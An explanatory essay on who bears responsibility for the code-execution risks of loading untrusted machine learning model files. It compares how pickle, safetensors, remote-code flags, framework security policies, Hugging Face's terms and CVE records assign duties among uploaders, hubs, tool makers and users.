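# Who is responsible for the security risks of loading untrusted machine learning models

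## How loading a model can run an attacker's code, and who could prevent it

People who train machine learning models often share them as files so that others can use them without paying to train them again. Much of this sharing happens through hubs, platforms that host models for download. The largest, the Hugging Face Hub, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026), a study of programs that read model files. After downloading a model, a user loads it with a program that reads the files and rebuilds the model in the computer's memory. With several common formats, reading the file can also run instructions that its author put there. These instructions run on the user's machine with the user's permissions, which security engineers call arbitrary code execution. The file's author, the hub, the makers of the loading software and the user could each help prevent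 this, but they disagree about whose job it is.

A model artifact is any file that people distribute as part of a model. Most of the data is weights, the numbers produced by training, which are stored in arrays called tensors. Most models also come with a configuration file that records the architecture (how many layers, of what type and size). A language model also needs a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, and often a chat template, which puts a conversation into the format the model requires. Some models include Python code. An array of numbers does nothing by itself, and the danger lies in loading, the step that turns these files back into a working model.

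### How a pickle file runs code

PyTorch is a framework, a software library for building, saving and loading models. Its documentation page *Serialization semantics* explains that a saved PyTorch file is a ZIP archive. One folder in the archive holds the raw numbers. A separate file, data.pkl, records which array is which and what kind of object each belongs to. That file is in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects.

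A pickle looks like data but works as a program. Python's developers describe it as "a program for a virtual pickle machine" in source comments that appear in Android's copy of the code. The machine has a stack, which is a pile of items that instructions add to and take from, and a memo, which stores items for later use. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and it carries out each instruction once, in order, until it reaches a stop.

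The documentation of Python's *pickle* module includes a harmless example, a file of a few dozen characters. Loading it goes like this:

1. The first instruction names a function, system, in a standard Python module called os. The machine imports the function and puts it on the stack. This function passes a line of text to the operating system as a command.
2. The next few instructions put the text "echo hello world" on the stack and wrap it up as an argument for a function. (The echo command prints whatever follows it.)
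3. An instruction called REDUCE takes the argument and the function off the stack, calls the function with that argument, and puts the result back. The words "hello world" appear on the screen.
4. The stop instruction ends the program. The machine returns whatever is on top of the stack as the loaded object, in this case the number 0, which means that the command succeeded.

Pickle calls functions during loading by design, because rebuilding complex objects requires it. A Python class can specify how to rebuild its objects by naming a function and the arguments for it. Python writes the function's name and arguments into the file when it saves such an object, and makes the call when it loads the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small invented library in which each tensor specifies a function that reads its weights back from disk. A benign model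 and a malicious one can use the same instructions, differing only in which function the file names and which arguments it supplies. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning pickled models, also attributes the risk to the operations that let pickle rebuild complex objects.

Pickle's one restriction is that a file can call only functions the loading machine can already import, because pickle saves a function's name without its code. This protects less than it might seem to, because Python includes exec, a function that runs any text as a program. An attacker can import exec and supply the program as text, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page explains. In the page's demonstration, the inserted code runs first and the expected data then loads intact, so a victim could end up with a working model and no sign that anything else had happened.

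According to Kellas and colleagues, security researchers have publicised the problem since 2011. Python's maintainers open their documentation with a warning never to unpickle data from an untrusted source. They also describe a partial remedy, in which a programmer replaces the part of the loader that performs imports with a version that accepts only names on an allowlist.

PyTorch's weights-only loading, the default since version 2.6, is a restricted loader of this sort. It accepts only the functions and classes needed for plain tensors and a few basic types, and it imports nothing while reading a file. The PyTorch maintainers say that it leaves fewer ways to attack, but that a file could still crash or stall the program or corrupt its memory.

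### Code or description, whole model or weights

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) compares the formats of five widely used frameworks by how a file represents a model and how much of the model it holds. A code-based format such as pickle stores program objects directly. A data-based format stores a description, such as a text in JSON (a plain notation for lists and labelled values) that gives each layer's type and size. Either kind of file may contain everything needed to restore the model in one step, or only the weights.

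Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a weights-only, data-based format. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) describes the layout as a number giving the size of the header, then a JSON header with each tensor's name and data type, then the tensors' values. The format has no field for an architecture or for a function to call. The table adds safetensors to a selection from Digregorio and colleagues' classification.

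| Format or loading mode | How it represents the model | What it restores | Where code can still enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, unrestricted | Pickle | Whole model | Any function the machine can import |
| PyTorch, weights-only | Pickle with an allowlist | Weights | Separately supplied model code |
| safetensors | JSON header and numbers | Weights | Separately supplied model code |
| Keras, safe mode on | JSON description | Whole model | Custom components; gaps in the checks |
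| skops (for scikit-learn) | JSON description | Whole model | Types the user approves; gaps in the checks |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Graph of computations | Whole model | Operations in the graph |
| ONNX | Graph of predefined operators | Whole model, mainly for running it | Operators added from outside libraries |

Keras, a framework closely tied to Google's TensorFlow, saves a model as an archive built around a JSON description, but loading that description can still be unsafe. Model builders can include a Lambda layer, which wraps arbitrary Python code, and Keras can embed the compiled code in the saved file. Safe mode, which is on by default, refuses to load this embedded code. Even without a Lambda layer, the loader has to turn names in the JSON into Python objects, so safety depends on which names it accepts. Digregorio and colleagues found ways past those checks in both Keras and skops.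 They conclude that the more a format can express, the more an attacker can do with it, whatever notation it uses.

Kellas and colleagues also tie a format's security to how expressive its operations are. Researchers disagree about ONNX, an exchange format meant to work across frameworks. Casey and colleagues list it among the formats open to injected code, while Digregorio and colleagues think code execution through it is unlikely. Kellas and colleagues group it with SavedModel as open to abuse in particular settings, with no attack yet seen in practice. ONNX's optional operators from outside libraries may explain the disagreement.

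### Where the model's code comes from

A file that contains only weights cannot run as a model. In PyTorch, the user creates an empty model from Python code that defines the architecture, then loads the saved weights into it. Someone has to supply that code, which is why Digregorio and colleagues write that weights-only files "merely shift the trust problem".

How much a weights-only file protects the user depends on who supplies the code for the model's architecture. If the architecture is common, its code is probably already in a library the user has installed and trusts for other reasons, so a weights-only file removes a real risk. But if the user copies the code from a stranger's web page, the stranger can put the attack there.

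The code can also come from the model's repository, the folder on a hub that holds its weights and other files. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) explains why builders do this. A team that invents a new way of encoding word positions, for example, has to publish the Python code that implements it, or every user must write it again. Hugging Face's transformers library, which many people use to load language models, can download and run those Python files when the user sets trust_remote_code, known as the remote-code flag, to true. PyTorch Hub, which loads models straight from the code-hosting site GitHub, has a similar setting called trust_repo.

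This second route does not depend on pickle. A repository can offer its weights in safetensors and still include a Python file that steals passwords, and that file runs with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. The flag permits whatever Python the repository supplies for loading. Unless the user has fixed a particular version, that includes any code added later by someone who hijacks the account. The flag can also fail. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in transformers that let a model's configuration bypass it.

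Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. On ModelScope, another large hub, the share was 4.65%, and all 26 models on PyTorch Hub depended on such code. They identified these repositories mostly by tags and file names, so some of the models counted might load without the custom code. The small percentage on Hugging Face understates how ordinary the practice is. Their example of a model loaded with the flag on is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025.

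### What each party can see and control

The uploader knows how the model was made and what each file is for. Uploaders choose the format, decide whether to include code, and protect their account passwords. They can also sign their uploads cryptographically, which proves where a file came from but, as Hugging Face notes, not that it is safe. Siddiq and colleagues consider malicious uploaders, reputable ones whose accounts an attacker has taken over, and careless ones who unintentionally publish insecure code. Duties placed on uploaders can influence only the last two groups. Hugging Face offers a tool that anyone can use to convert the PyTorch files in a public repository to safetensors, but the result is submitted as a proposed change, which the owner can ignore.

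The hub can inspect every file it hosts, and it knows who uploaded each one and how many people download it. It can scan, label, restrict or remove files. Hugging Face runs a general antivirus program on each upload and also lists the functions that each pickle file imports, highlighting suspicious ones. It can do this without running the file, because software can read a pickle's instructions without carrying them out. However, this method can miss some imports. *DITTO* explains that a pickle can refer to a function by a code number, and the function behind that number can depend on a registry on the machine that loads the file.

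Hub operators also don't see how a user loads a model, with which settings, or on what sort of computer, and they don't see models sent by email. Hubs differ in how much they host. Users can run a model from Kaggle Models inside Kaggle's own isolated notebooks, whereas PyTorch Hub leaves the files on GitHub.

Framework maintainers never see the particular file a user loads, but they decide for all users which formats the loader accepts, what it refuses, and which setting applies when the user chooses none. A secure default protects the user unless the user deliberately turns it off. The maintainers also write the message that appears when a protection blocks a file. When weights-only loading rejects a PyTorch file, the error message gives two options, both only for users who trust the source: switch the protection off, or add the rejected function to the allowlist. Switching the protection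 off takes a one-word change, which may tempt a user who wants the model to load.

Users often load models through another library built on the framework, and that library's maintainers can undo the framework's choice. Kellas and colleagues give the example of flair, a text-processing library built on PyTorch. Flair's models use functions outside PyTorch's allowlist, so its maintainers switch off weights-only loading inside flair's own loading function. Someone who follows the instructions for one flair model with over a million downloads calls that function without ever seeing the setting. Hugging Face's scanner does mark some of the model's imports as suspicious. To establish that the model was harmless, Kellas and colleagues had to review its operations by hand and then read flair's source code. Flair's maintainers know which functions a legitimate flair model needs, while the hub and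 the user mostly have to guess.

Hugging Face holds two of these positions, since it runs the hub and maintains transformers, and it may have different responsibilities in each. In September 2026 it confirmed that transformers had been saving one kind of repository code to the user's disk before checking for consent, although the code did not run if the user declined. In a statement published by the vulnerability coordination centre CERT/CC, the company classed this as an issue in the client library and noted that none of its hosted services runs the affected part of the library.

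The person or organisation that loads the model makes the final decision about whether to load it, and with which flags and software version. They alone decide what else the program can reach, since they choose whether to run it in an isolated environment or on a laptop full of saved passwords. They can also use a PyTorch setting that forces weights-only loading everywhere, even where another library has turned it off, though a model that needs the blocked functions will then fail to load. But they have little information about the model itself, only a name, a download count, perhaps a label from a scanner, and a binary file that few of them could read.

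Malicious models can also harm people who had no part in sharing or loading them. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face that steal credentials or open a remote connection to the victim's machine. That machine may hold records belonging to customers, patients or colleagues, who have no way of knowing that anyone loaded a model.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

The attacker is always to blame. People disagree about who must guard against the attacker, and the disagreement is confusing partly because they use "responsible" in four senses.

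A party can be responsible for harm in four senses. The first is that it could have prevented the harm. The second is that it promised to protect against it. A maker that calls a protection a security boundary commits to treating any way through it as a flaw that it must fix, while a maker that offers the same protection as a convenience commits to much less. The third is legal liability, where a court or regulator can make the party pay or change its conduct. The fourth is bearing the loss, by paying for the clean-up, replacing the stolen credentials or living with the exposure of private data.

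The people harmed by an attack may not be the ones who could have prevented it. Suppose an attacker publishes a hostile model in flair's format, and an employee of a small firm loads it with the function that flair's instructions recommend. PyTorch's maintainers had supplied a protection, but flair's maintainers had switched it off so that honest models would load. Hugging Face's hub may have shown a warning, but it also shows one on harmless flair models. The employee could have used an isolated machine and did not. Each of these parties could have made the attack harder, but Hugging Face tells users that checking a file is up to them. Regardless of who is legally liable, the firm has to clean up, and clients whose records were on the computer are also harmed, though they could have taken none of these precautions.

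## What tool makers and hosting platforms say in their policies

In the example of the small firm, several parties could have made the attack harder. Most of the evidence on whether any of them had promised to do so is in writing. Framework maintainers publish security policies, in which they state how to report a flaw and what they will treat as one. Hub operators publish help pages and terms of service. Nearly all of these maintainers and operators leave the user to decide whether to trust a model. They differ in how much protection they offer before the user decides, and in whether they accept a duty to repair that protection when it fails.

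### Frameworks: a model is a program

PyTorch's *Security Policy* (version 2.6.0) says that PyTorch models are programs, so running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. It recommends running such models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. It also advises users to prefer safetensors where it suits the model and to check who wrote any accompanying Python code. It says that loading an untrusted file with weights-only loading switched off "MUST never be done". The policy states that none of the topics in this advice "are considered vulnerabilities of Pytorch", so the maintainers would not treat it as a flaw in PyTorch if a user ignored the advice and a malicious pickle file stole their passwords.

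Weights-only loading is one of those topics. The maintainers call it "secure to our knowledge", but warn that it gives an attacker much more to work with than safetensors does. Taken literally, the exclusion would mean that even a bypass of weights-only loading is not a PyTorch vulnerability. Users can't tell from the wording, but the maintainers probably mean to exclude only cases where users turn the protection off, since it would be odd to recommend a protection and then refuse to fix it.

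PyTorch added the exclusion later. In version 1.13.1, its *Reporting Security Issues* file was seven lines long. It asked for reports, promised to investigate them, and linked to a separate page on what not to report. By version 2.6.0, the file had grown to 87 lines. The maintainers now give users much better advice and have ruled out a class of complaints in advance.

The developers of TensorFlow take a similar position in an undated document on using the framework securely. A TensorFlow model is a graph of computations that the framework carries out. They say the available operations are so powerful that users should assume a SavedModel file from a stranger can run arbitrary code. Anyone who controls the model therefore controls the program, and a bug that only a malicious model can trigger adds little to what the attacker can already do. For this reason, the developers count memory corruption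 as a security issue only if an attacker can exploit it through a benign, production-grade model. They ask people who report such bugs to demonstrate them on a model published by Alphabet, Google's parent company.

TensorFlow's developers say they recognise vulnerabilities "only when they occur in scenarios that we outline as safe". These scenarios include processing files from strangers in several image, sound and data formats, such as PNG, WAV and CSV. The developers make no such commitment for models, and they write that there are currently no good ways to detect malicious ones.

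They also warn about files that hold only a model's stored values. If a program uses text from such a file to decide where to save its results, an attacker who changes the text can make the program overwrite something else. Neither the hub nor the framework's maintainers could easily foresee this, because the danger depends on how the user's own program uses the value.

Scikit-learn, a library for methods such as decision trees and regression, supports several ways of saving a model. *Model persistence*, part of its version 1.9 documentation, advises readers who don't "absolutely" trust a model's source to avoid pickle and consider skops. It ranks ONNX as the most secure option for people who only need predictions, but still recommends running it in a sandbox because an ONNX file can represent arbitrary computations.

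The skops option depends heavily on the user's judgement. Skops lists the types in a file that it does not already trust, and the user passes the approved ones to the loader. In scikit-learn's sample code, one line gets the list and the next approves everything on it. A comment between the two lines tells the programmer to investigate the contents and load the file only if they trust everything they see. Someone who copies and runs the sample approves every type without looking. Even a careful user sees only a list of Python names and has to know which are dangerous.

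Keras's maintainers give less advice. In *Whole model saving & loading*, an undated page of the Keras 3 documentation, they describe safe mode as a setting that disallows "unsafe lambda deserialization", which means loading code embedded in Lambda layers. They warn that loading a model with safe mode off can run arbitrary code. The page doesn't cover what an attacker could still do with safe mode on, so a reader might conclude that it blocks every attack, although Google's security team no longer treats it as a security boundary. The page is also out of date. It lists safe mode as applying only to the current Keras format, but Digregorio and colleagues report that Keras 3.11.3 extended it to the older HDF5 format.

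The most direct statement of who is responsible is in *Spark ML Model Security*, part of the 2026 documentation for version 4.2.0 of Apache Spark, a system for processing large datasets across many computers. Its section "Responsibility of End Users" says that responsibility "ultimately lies with the end user or deploying organization". It says users should verify where a model came from, check that nobody has altered it, assess the risk before deployment and apply the same controls as for any other outside software. The maintainers add that frameworks can provide safeguards but cannot guarantee security for arbitrary models from third parties.

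They derive this duty from a technical claim, that loading a model is equivalent to loading code. They apply the claim equally to scikit-learn, PyTorch and TensorFlow, which is too broad, because loading safetensors weights into an installed library's architecture runs none of the uploader's code. Whether the claim holds depends partly on which formats the framework's maintainers support and which they make the default. Since the maintainers helped create the risk, the claim can't settle by itself who should guard against it.

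### Programs that run language models

Many people run open language models through a program such as llama.cpp, which is popular on personal computers, instead of calling a framework directly. In llama.cpp's *Security Policy*, as packaged with build 7593, the maintainers tell users to "always" execute untrusted models in an isolated environment, while PyTorch's maintainers say only that users should prefer to. They tell users who can't isolate a model to compare the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with a known good value. Like PyTorch's maintainers, they don't count anything covered by their advice on secure use as a vulnerability. They describe themselves as volunteers working "on a reasonable-effort basis" and ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone makes it public.

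vLLM is a program for serving language models to many users at once. Its *Security Policy* refers readers to PyTorch's policy for advice on handling models. The maintainers reserve their highest severity grade for flaws that an attacker can exploit without interaction from the victim, so an attack that works only if someone chooses to load a hostile model does not seem to qualify.

vLLM's separate guide for version 0.26.0, *Security*, is addressed to operators, the people who run a vLLM server. vLLM caches some files to avoid creating or downloading them again. It loads them without checking their integrity, even in formats that can run code, so the operator must keep untrusted people from writing to the cache. The maintainers also warn that loading adapters (small sets of extra weights that modify a model) into a running server is "not a secure operation", and the feature stays off unless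 the operator enables it in two places. They also treat a user's refusal of remote code as binding. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, versions from 0.10.1 onward overrode that refusal in two model implementations until version 0.18.0 fixed the flaw.

The agreement among these four projects' policies is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least some of the text is borrowed. The PyTorch and llama.cpp policies contain the same sentence about how a model's trustworthiness is not binary, followed by the same advice to match one's caution to the situation. The llama.cpp policy also has a passage on keeping different users' models apart that closely follows TensorFlow's, and vLLM's maintainers point to PyTorch.

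A project can also give users a way to enforce the rule. MLflow, a tool for recording, packaging and deploying models, won't load models able to run code if MLFLOW_ALLOW_MODEL_CODE_EXECUTION is set to false. Its documentation applies this setting to SHAP explainers, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's prediction and which MLflow still saves with pickle. An organisation that knows about the setting can use it instead of relying on each employee to remember the warning.

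### What Hugging Face promises and disclaims

Hugging Face commits to more than the framework maintainers do. According to its *Malware Scanning* page, the company scans every file in a repository each time someone saves a change. It warns users about unsafe files and advises the repository's owner to remove them, but it does not commit to removing them itself, and the owner may be the attacker. A file without a badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed.

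Two outside security companies, Protect AI and JFrog, also scan models. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI says that the hub has become a popular place to share models and that the company would "like to protect the community" from dangerous formats. Its *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog says that code inside a model's weights isn't always malicious, so to reduce false alarms, JFrog's program analyses what the code does.

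Hugging Face warns on its page about pickle scanning that the scan is not foolproof and that it is "your responsibility as a user to check if something is safe". The company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe functions on a best-effort basis and does not actively audit the Python packages they come from. The page has no date but is plainly old, since it describes safetensors as an experiment. Hugging Face advises users to load files from people they trust, look for signed uploads or use another format. This advice would not help a user determine whether a particular pickle file from a stranger is safe.

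Hugging Face has a separate *Security Policy* for transformers, its library for loading models. The version in circulation in January 2025 "heavily" recommends safetensors, the format the library loads by default when available. Users who want to rule out other formats have to set the use_safetensors parameter, which makes loading fail if the repository has no safetensors file. For models that need the remote-code flag, the policy says users should "always" read the repository's Python files first and fix a particular version. Reading the code is sensible for a programmer with time to spare, but it's a lot to expect from someone following a three-line example to try out a new model.

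Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), effective from 15 September 2022, make uploaders "solely responsible" for what they post. Users download content at their own risk. Hugging Face supplies its services and the hub's content "as is", without warranties. The terms exclude Hugging Face's liability for indirect losses, including lost data, and cap any remaining liability at what the user paid over the previous twelve months, or $50 for a free service. The cap does not apply to fraud, gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct.

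Users also agree to cover Hugging Face's costs if their use of the service leads to a claim against the company, unless the claim arises directly from that sort of serious misconduct by Hugging Face. This includes claims over content they only used. In the earlier example, if the small firm's clients sued Hugging Face over their exposed records, Hugging Face could invoke the terms to ask the firm to pay for the company's defence. The terms also list transformers among the company's services, so the disclaimers protect Hugging Face both as the host of a model and as the maker of the software that loads it. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service* (2026), a record from a service that tracks such terms, dates the latest revision to 5 May 2026 and shows the clause on sole responsibility unchanged. Other clauses may have changed since 2022.

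Uploaders get little specific instruction on how to meet this responsibility. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025), which gives recommendations for people who create and distribute models, suggests considering a safe format before starting to build. Those who already have a model can convert it before sharing it. Hugging Face also recommends safetensors to uploaders. Neither company requires a safe format, so uploaders can still use pickle.

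### Why Hugging Face did not ban pickle

Hugging Face gave its fullest account of its position in April 2024, when it announced a partnership with the cloud security firm Wiz. Wiz's researchers had used pickle files to run their own code inside the isolated environments where Hugging Face runs models, and had found weaknesses in the isolation. Hugging Face said it had since fixed them. The company was in a user's position, loading strangers' models on its own machines. The weaknesses existed even though it had security staff and was already using a sandbox, the precaution that framework maintainers recommend most often.

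Hugging Face set out three options for pickle files: ban them, do nothing, or allow them while reducing the risk as far as practicable. It chose the third "for now", explaining that many developers still used pickle, often for tests or other low-risk work where they preferred a familiar, easy format to a secure one. It wanted to let them keep the tools they had chosen. In return, it took on documenting the danger, scanning files, labelling unsafe models, developing safetensors and isolating the parts of its own systems that run models, which it called a burden on its engineering and security teams. The company also said that it might end support for pickle, possibly "in the near future", and urged developers to start converting their files.

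Hugging Face's reluctance to ban pickle files is understandable, because a ban would have made many existing models unavailable. But its reasons don't explain why it chose this middle course over a stricter one. For example, it could have kept old pickle files and refused new ones, or required uploaders to provide a safetensors copy as well. Either rule would have inconvenienced some uploaders but left existing models in place.

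Hugging Face also complained that "upstream" open-source communities, meaning the projects whose software it builds on, and large technology and security firms "have been largely silent on contributing to solutions". The complaint is partly fair. A hub can label a dangerous file, but it can't change what PyTorch does when a user loads it, and at that time PyTorch did not yet use weights-only loading by default. But the same announcement credits several outsiders with helping. Hugging Face developed its pickle scanner with Microsoft, where Matthieu Maitre had started the project, and the AI organisations EleutherAI and Stability AI collaborated on an audit of safetensors by the security firm Trail of Bits. It would also have been fairer to call PyTorch slow than silent, since Hugging Face's older page on pickle scanning links to a discussion among PyTorch developers about loading only weights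 by default, a change they eventually made in version 2.6.

In the announcement, Hugging Face calls moving away from pickle a "shared responsibility", but its scanning page makes users responsible for checking files. These statements are compatible, because replacing a format is a different task from checking a particular file. However, the more slowly the industry replaces pickle, the more files users must check themselves.

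### How the Milan researchers classified frameworks and hubs

A study by Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano examined five popular frameworks (TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost) and five hubs (Hugging Face, Kaggle Models, PyTorch Hub, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub), chosen using a 2022 survey of practitioners. The researchers read the official documentation and labelled each way of sharing models as "security-oriented" or not. A method counted as security-oriented if its makers claimed security properties for it or if its design implicitly provided some, so the label doesn't show whether a protection works.

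The researchers classified each framework format or setting separately, and seven of the thirteen qualified. Each of the five frameworks has at least one option that qualifies and one that doesn't. PyTorch qualifies only with weights-only loading on. XGBoost, a library for combining many decision trees, qualifies when it saves a model as JSON, although its developers don't advertise this as a security feature. They recommend pickle when people need to keep certain training settings with the model. Users' exposure therefore depends less on which framework they use than on which option they choose or get from a tutorial or another library.

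Among the hubs, only Hugging Face documents automated scanning of the models users upload. Kaggle documents no malware or pickle scanning for user-contributed models, and relies instead on isolated notebooks and standard formats. The isolation protects users only until they download a model and run it elsewhere. PyTorch Hub fetches code from a GitHub repository and runs it without any automated scan or integrity check. PyTorch's team maintains an official list of models, to which people can propose additions, but the loading command also accepts any other public repository. The trust_repo setting lets users approve a repository but gives them no information about its code.

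TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub publish no scanning procedures either. According to Digregorio and colleagues, they rely on the framework's standard format for security. TensorFlow Hub, which moved its models to Kaggle in 2023, uses SavedModel, which TensorFlow's own developers say can run arbitrary code. Those developers tell people to use a sandbox, which leaves the work to users, though no one has argued that users are best placed to do it.

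Digregorio and colleagues conclude that most frameworks and hubs address the risk "partially at best", often by shifting responsibility to the user. The word "shifting" implies that the responsibility first belonged to someone else, which Spark's maintainers, for example, would dispute. The classification also depends on what each organisation chose to publish, so it could miss checks that a hub runs but doesn't describe. The researchers left out Ollama, which distributes language models and runs them on users' computers. They name formats made specifically for language models as a subject for future work.

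The table sets out the main policies side by side. The entries for Kaggle Models and PyTorch Hub follow Digregorio and colleagues.

| Party | What it undertakes | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Investigate reported flaws; provide weights-only loading | Isolate untrusted models; check who wrote the code |
| TensorFlow | Fix flaws in the uses it lists as safe | Put every untrusted model in a sandbox |
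| scikit-learn | Rank the ways of saving a model by risk | Judge the source; review the types in a skops file |
| Keras | Block code embedded in Lambda layers by default | Handle whatever safe mode does not cover |
| Apache Spark | No guarantee for third-party models | Verify, assess and isolate models |
| llama.cpp | Reasonable effort by volunteers to fix flaws | Always isolate untrusted models |
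| vLLM | Keep some risky features off by default | Protect the cache and the network |
| Hugging Face, as maker of transformers | Prefer safetensors; require a flag for remote code | Read the code and fix a version |
| Hugging Face, as hub | Scan every file and warn about unsafe ones | Decide whether a file is safe; bear most losses |
| Kaggle Models | Isolated notebooks | Protect any machine outside Kaggle |
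| PyTorch Hub | An official list of models | Check any code that it downloads |

### Whether anyone follows the policies

These policies show how organisations assign duties, but not whether users have read them or whether the organisations follow them. For example, scikit-learn's maintainers tell people to inspect a list of types, but their documentation doesn't record how many do.

Some evidence suggests that policies can also fail on the tool makers' side. A researcher found that Keras silently ignored safe mode when loading HDF5 files, and Google's reward programme for security reports referred them to the Keras team. According to GitHub's published advisory, *GHSA-36RR-WW3J-VRJV* (2025), the researcher emailed the address in Keras's security policy and received no response. They then submitted the report privately through GitHub, and the Keras team fixed the flaw. One unanswered email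 doesn't prove that a team neglects its reports, but it does mean that a published contact address is weak evidence of a working process.

Users can also break one library's policy by following another library's instructions, without having read or rejected the policy. For example, anyone who follows flair's instructions to try a stranger's model breaks PyTorch's rule against loading untrusted files with weights-only loading off.

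## How vulnerability records settle whether a flaw is the maker's fault

A library's maker states its own duties in its security policy. Someone who finds a way to attack the library's users can contest that policy by requesting a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Whoever writes the record has to decide whether the software has a flaw or the user took a known risk. The decision doesn't bind any court, but it determines whether security teams get an alert, and often whether anyone writes a patch.

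### How a flaw gets a record

The CVE Program is a voluntary international scheme in which almost 500 organisations, called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), can issue records. Many of them make the software in question. The *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the first opportunity to issue a record to the CNA whose remit fits best, usually the maker. If the maker is unwilling or doesn't answer, the finder can go to a CNA of last resort. One of these is MITRE, the American non-profit that is also the programme's secretariat. It accepts requests from finders whose claims it judges unique and valid, so a maker can't keep a flaw out of the catalogue just by refusing to list it.

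The rules define a vulnerability partly as something that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A CNA therefore has to ask what the software was supposed to prevent, as well as how much damage an attacker could do. An implicit policy can include expectations that the maker created without writing them down.

Under the rules, CNAs should count an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, particularly if its effect would surprise users or it lets an attacker in directly. They may make an exception for a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. They should not issue a record when an authorised user changes a setting and the documentation explains the danger, such as when a user turns off weights-only loading in PyTorch. The rules took effect on 25 August 2026 and don't apply retroactively. They reflect the programme's current reasoning, but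 CNAs may have worked from different wording in the older cases below.

CVE records mostly leave out hubs and uploaders, so in practice they divide fault between the maker of the loading software and the person using it. CNAs must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, so a hostile model normally gets no record, although a legitimate product that an attacker has altered may qualify. A scanner that misses the hostile model usually doesn't get a record either, because the rules exclude ways around "inherently imperfect detection" unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw.

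Makers and third parties can dispute a record after publication. Under an older version of the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, each side had to document its reasons, and a CNA of last resort could publish a record with a "disputed" tag when the evidence didn't prove that a vulnerability existed. Disputes are rare, and the tag seldom leads to withdrawal. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley, a member of the programme's board, counted 120 disputed records among about 40,480 numbered for 2025. The programme had withdrawn another 18 after a dispute, compared with 82 for 2024.

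News of a record spreads quickly. Red Hat's *Bug 2396645 (CVE-2025-9905)* (2025), an entry in the Linux company's tracker, appeared about 45 minutes after Google published a record for a flaw in Keras. Many organisations run software that compares new records with what they have installed, and some must then act by a deadline. The US cybersecurity agency CISA issues binding directives to federal agencies. According to runZero, one of these, BOD 26-04, ranks flaws by risk and includes remediation within three days. Elsewhere, the duty to update usually comes from an organisation's own policy or contracts.

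### What the severity score measures

Most records carry a score from 0 to 10 under a system called CVSS, which does not assess fault. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about whether the attacker can strike over a network, whether the attack is difficult, whether the attacker needs an account on the machine, whether the victim has to do anything, and how badly the attack could affect the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. A formula turns the answers into the score.

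Analysts also answer these questions inconsistently for malicious models. The table compares three flaws, using scores from Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* for the first row, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) for the second and OSV's entry on CVE-2026-4372 for the third. The analysts gave the same answers to every other question.

| Flaw | Where the attack comes from | Must the victim act? | Score |
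|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | Network | No | 9.8 |
| PyTorch, January 2026 | Network | Yes | 8.8 |
| Transformers, CVE-2026-4372 | Local machine | Yes | 7.8 |

In all three cases, a user obtains a stranger's model and loads it. The scores differ by two points only because analysts made different choices about whether loading counts as an action by the victim and whether a downloaded file counts as a network attack or a local one. A security team that fixes everything above 9 first would fix some of these flaws before others for no good reason.

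### Scikit-learn and the documented danger

On 15 May 2020, MITRE published a vulnerability record for scikit-learn. Many people save scikit-learn models with joblib, a companion library that uses pickle. The finder of the flaw had shown that a hostile file could run commands when someone opened it with joblib's loading function. NVD scored the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

Within three days, the CVE Program's *CVE-2020-13092* (2020) also included a note that unnamed third parties dispute the issue because the function "is documented as unsafe and it is the user's responsibility" to use it securely. The record links to both the finder's report and the page where scikit-learn's maintainers describe the danger.

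The objection is convincing as an argument about software defects. The function behaved as documented, and the finder had rediscovered a well-known property of pickle. Joblib's developers couldn't have patched the behaviour without removing the ability to rebuild arbitrary Python objects, which was the reason people used the function.

The maker's warning is less convincing as an argument about responsibility in general. It shows that the maker told users about a danger, but not that users are in a good position to avoid it or that the maker was right to offer the function without a safer alternative. Someone who copies a loading command from a tutorial may never open the page with the warning.

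More than six years later, the record is still disputed. Debian's *CVE-2020-13092*, a page from the team that maintains Debian Linux, listed scikit-learn as vulnerable in every current release in December 2026. The listed versions include 1.9.0, although the original record covers only versions up to 0.23.0. Debian has no fix and rates the urgency "unimportant". An organisation whose software sorts alerts by score would see a critical flaw that no update removes, while the people who package the library have decided that it doesn't need a fix.

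### PyTorch and the protection that failed

The outcome was different when the researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run code even with PyTorch's weights-only loading turned on. Zhou's report, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025), is only a few sentences long and hardly discusses the technical fault. Zhou argued that PyTorch's documentation described weights-only loading as safe, that people used it for that reason, and that it didn't protect them.

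PyTorch's maintainers accepted the argument and published the report on their own project page in April 2025 as advisory CVE-2025-32434. They directed users to version 2.6.0, which contained the fix. This supports the narrower reading of their security policy, that it excludes only harm to people who turn the protection off.

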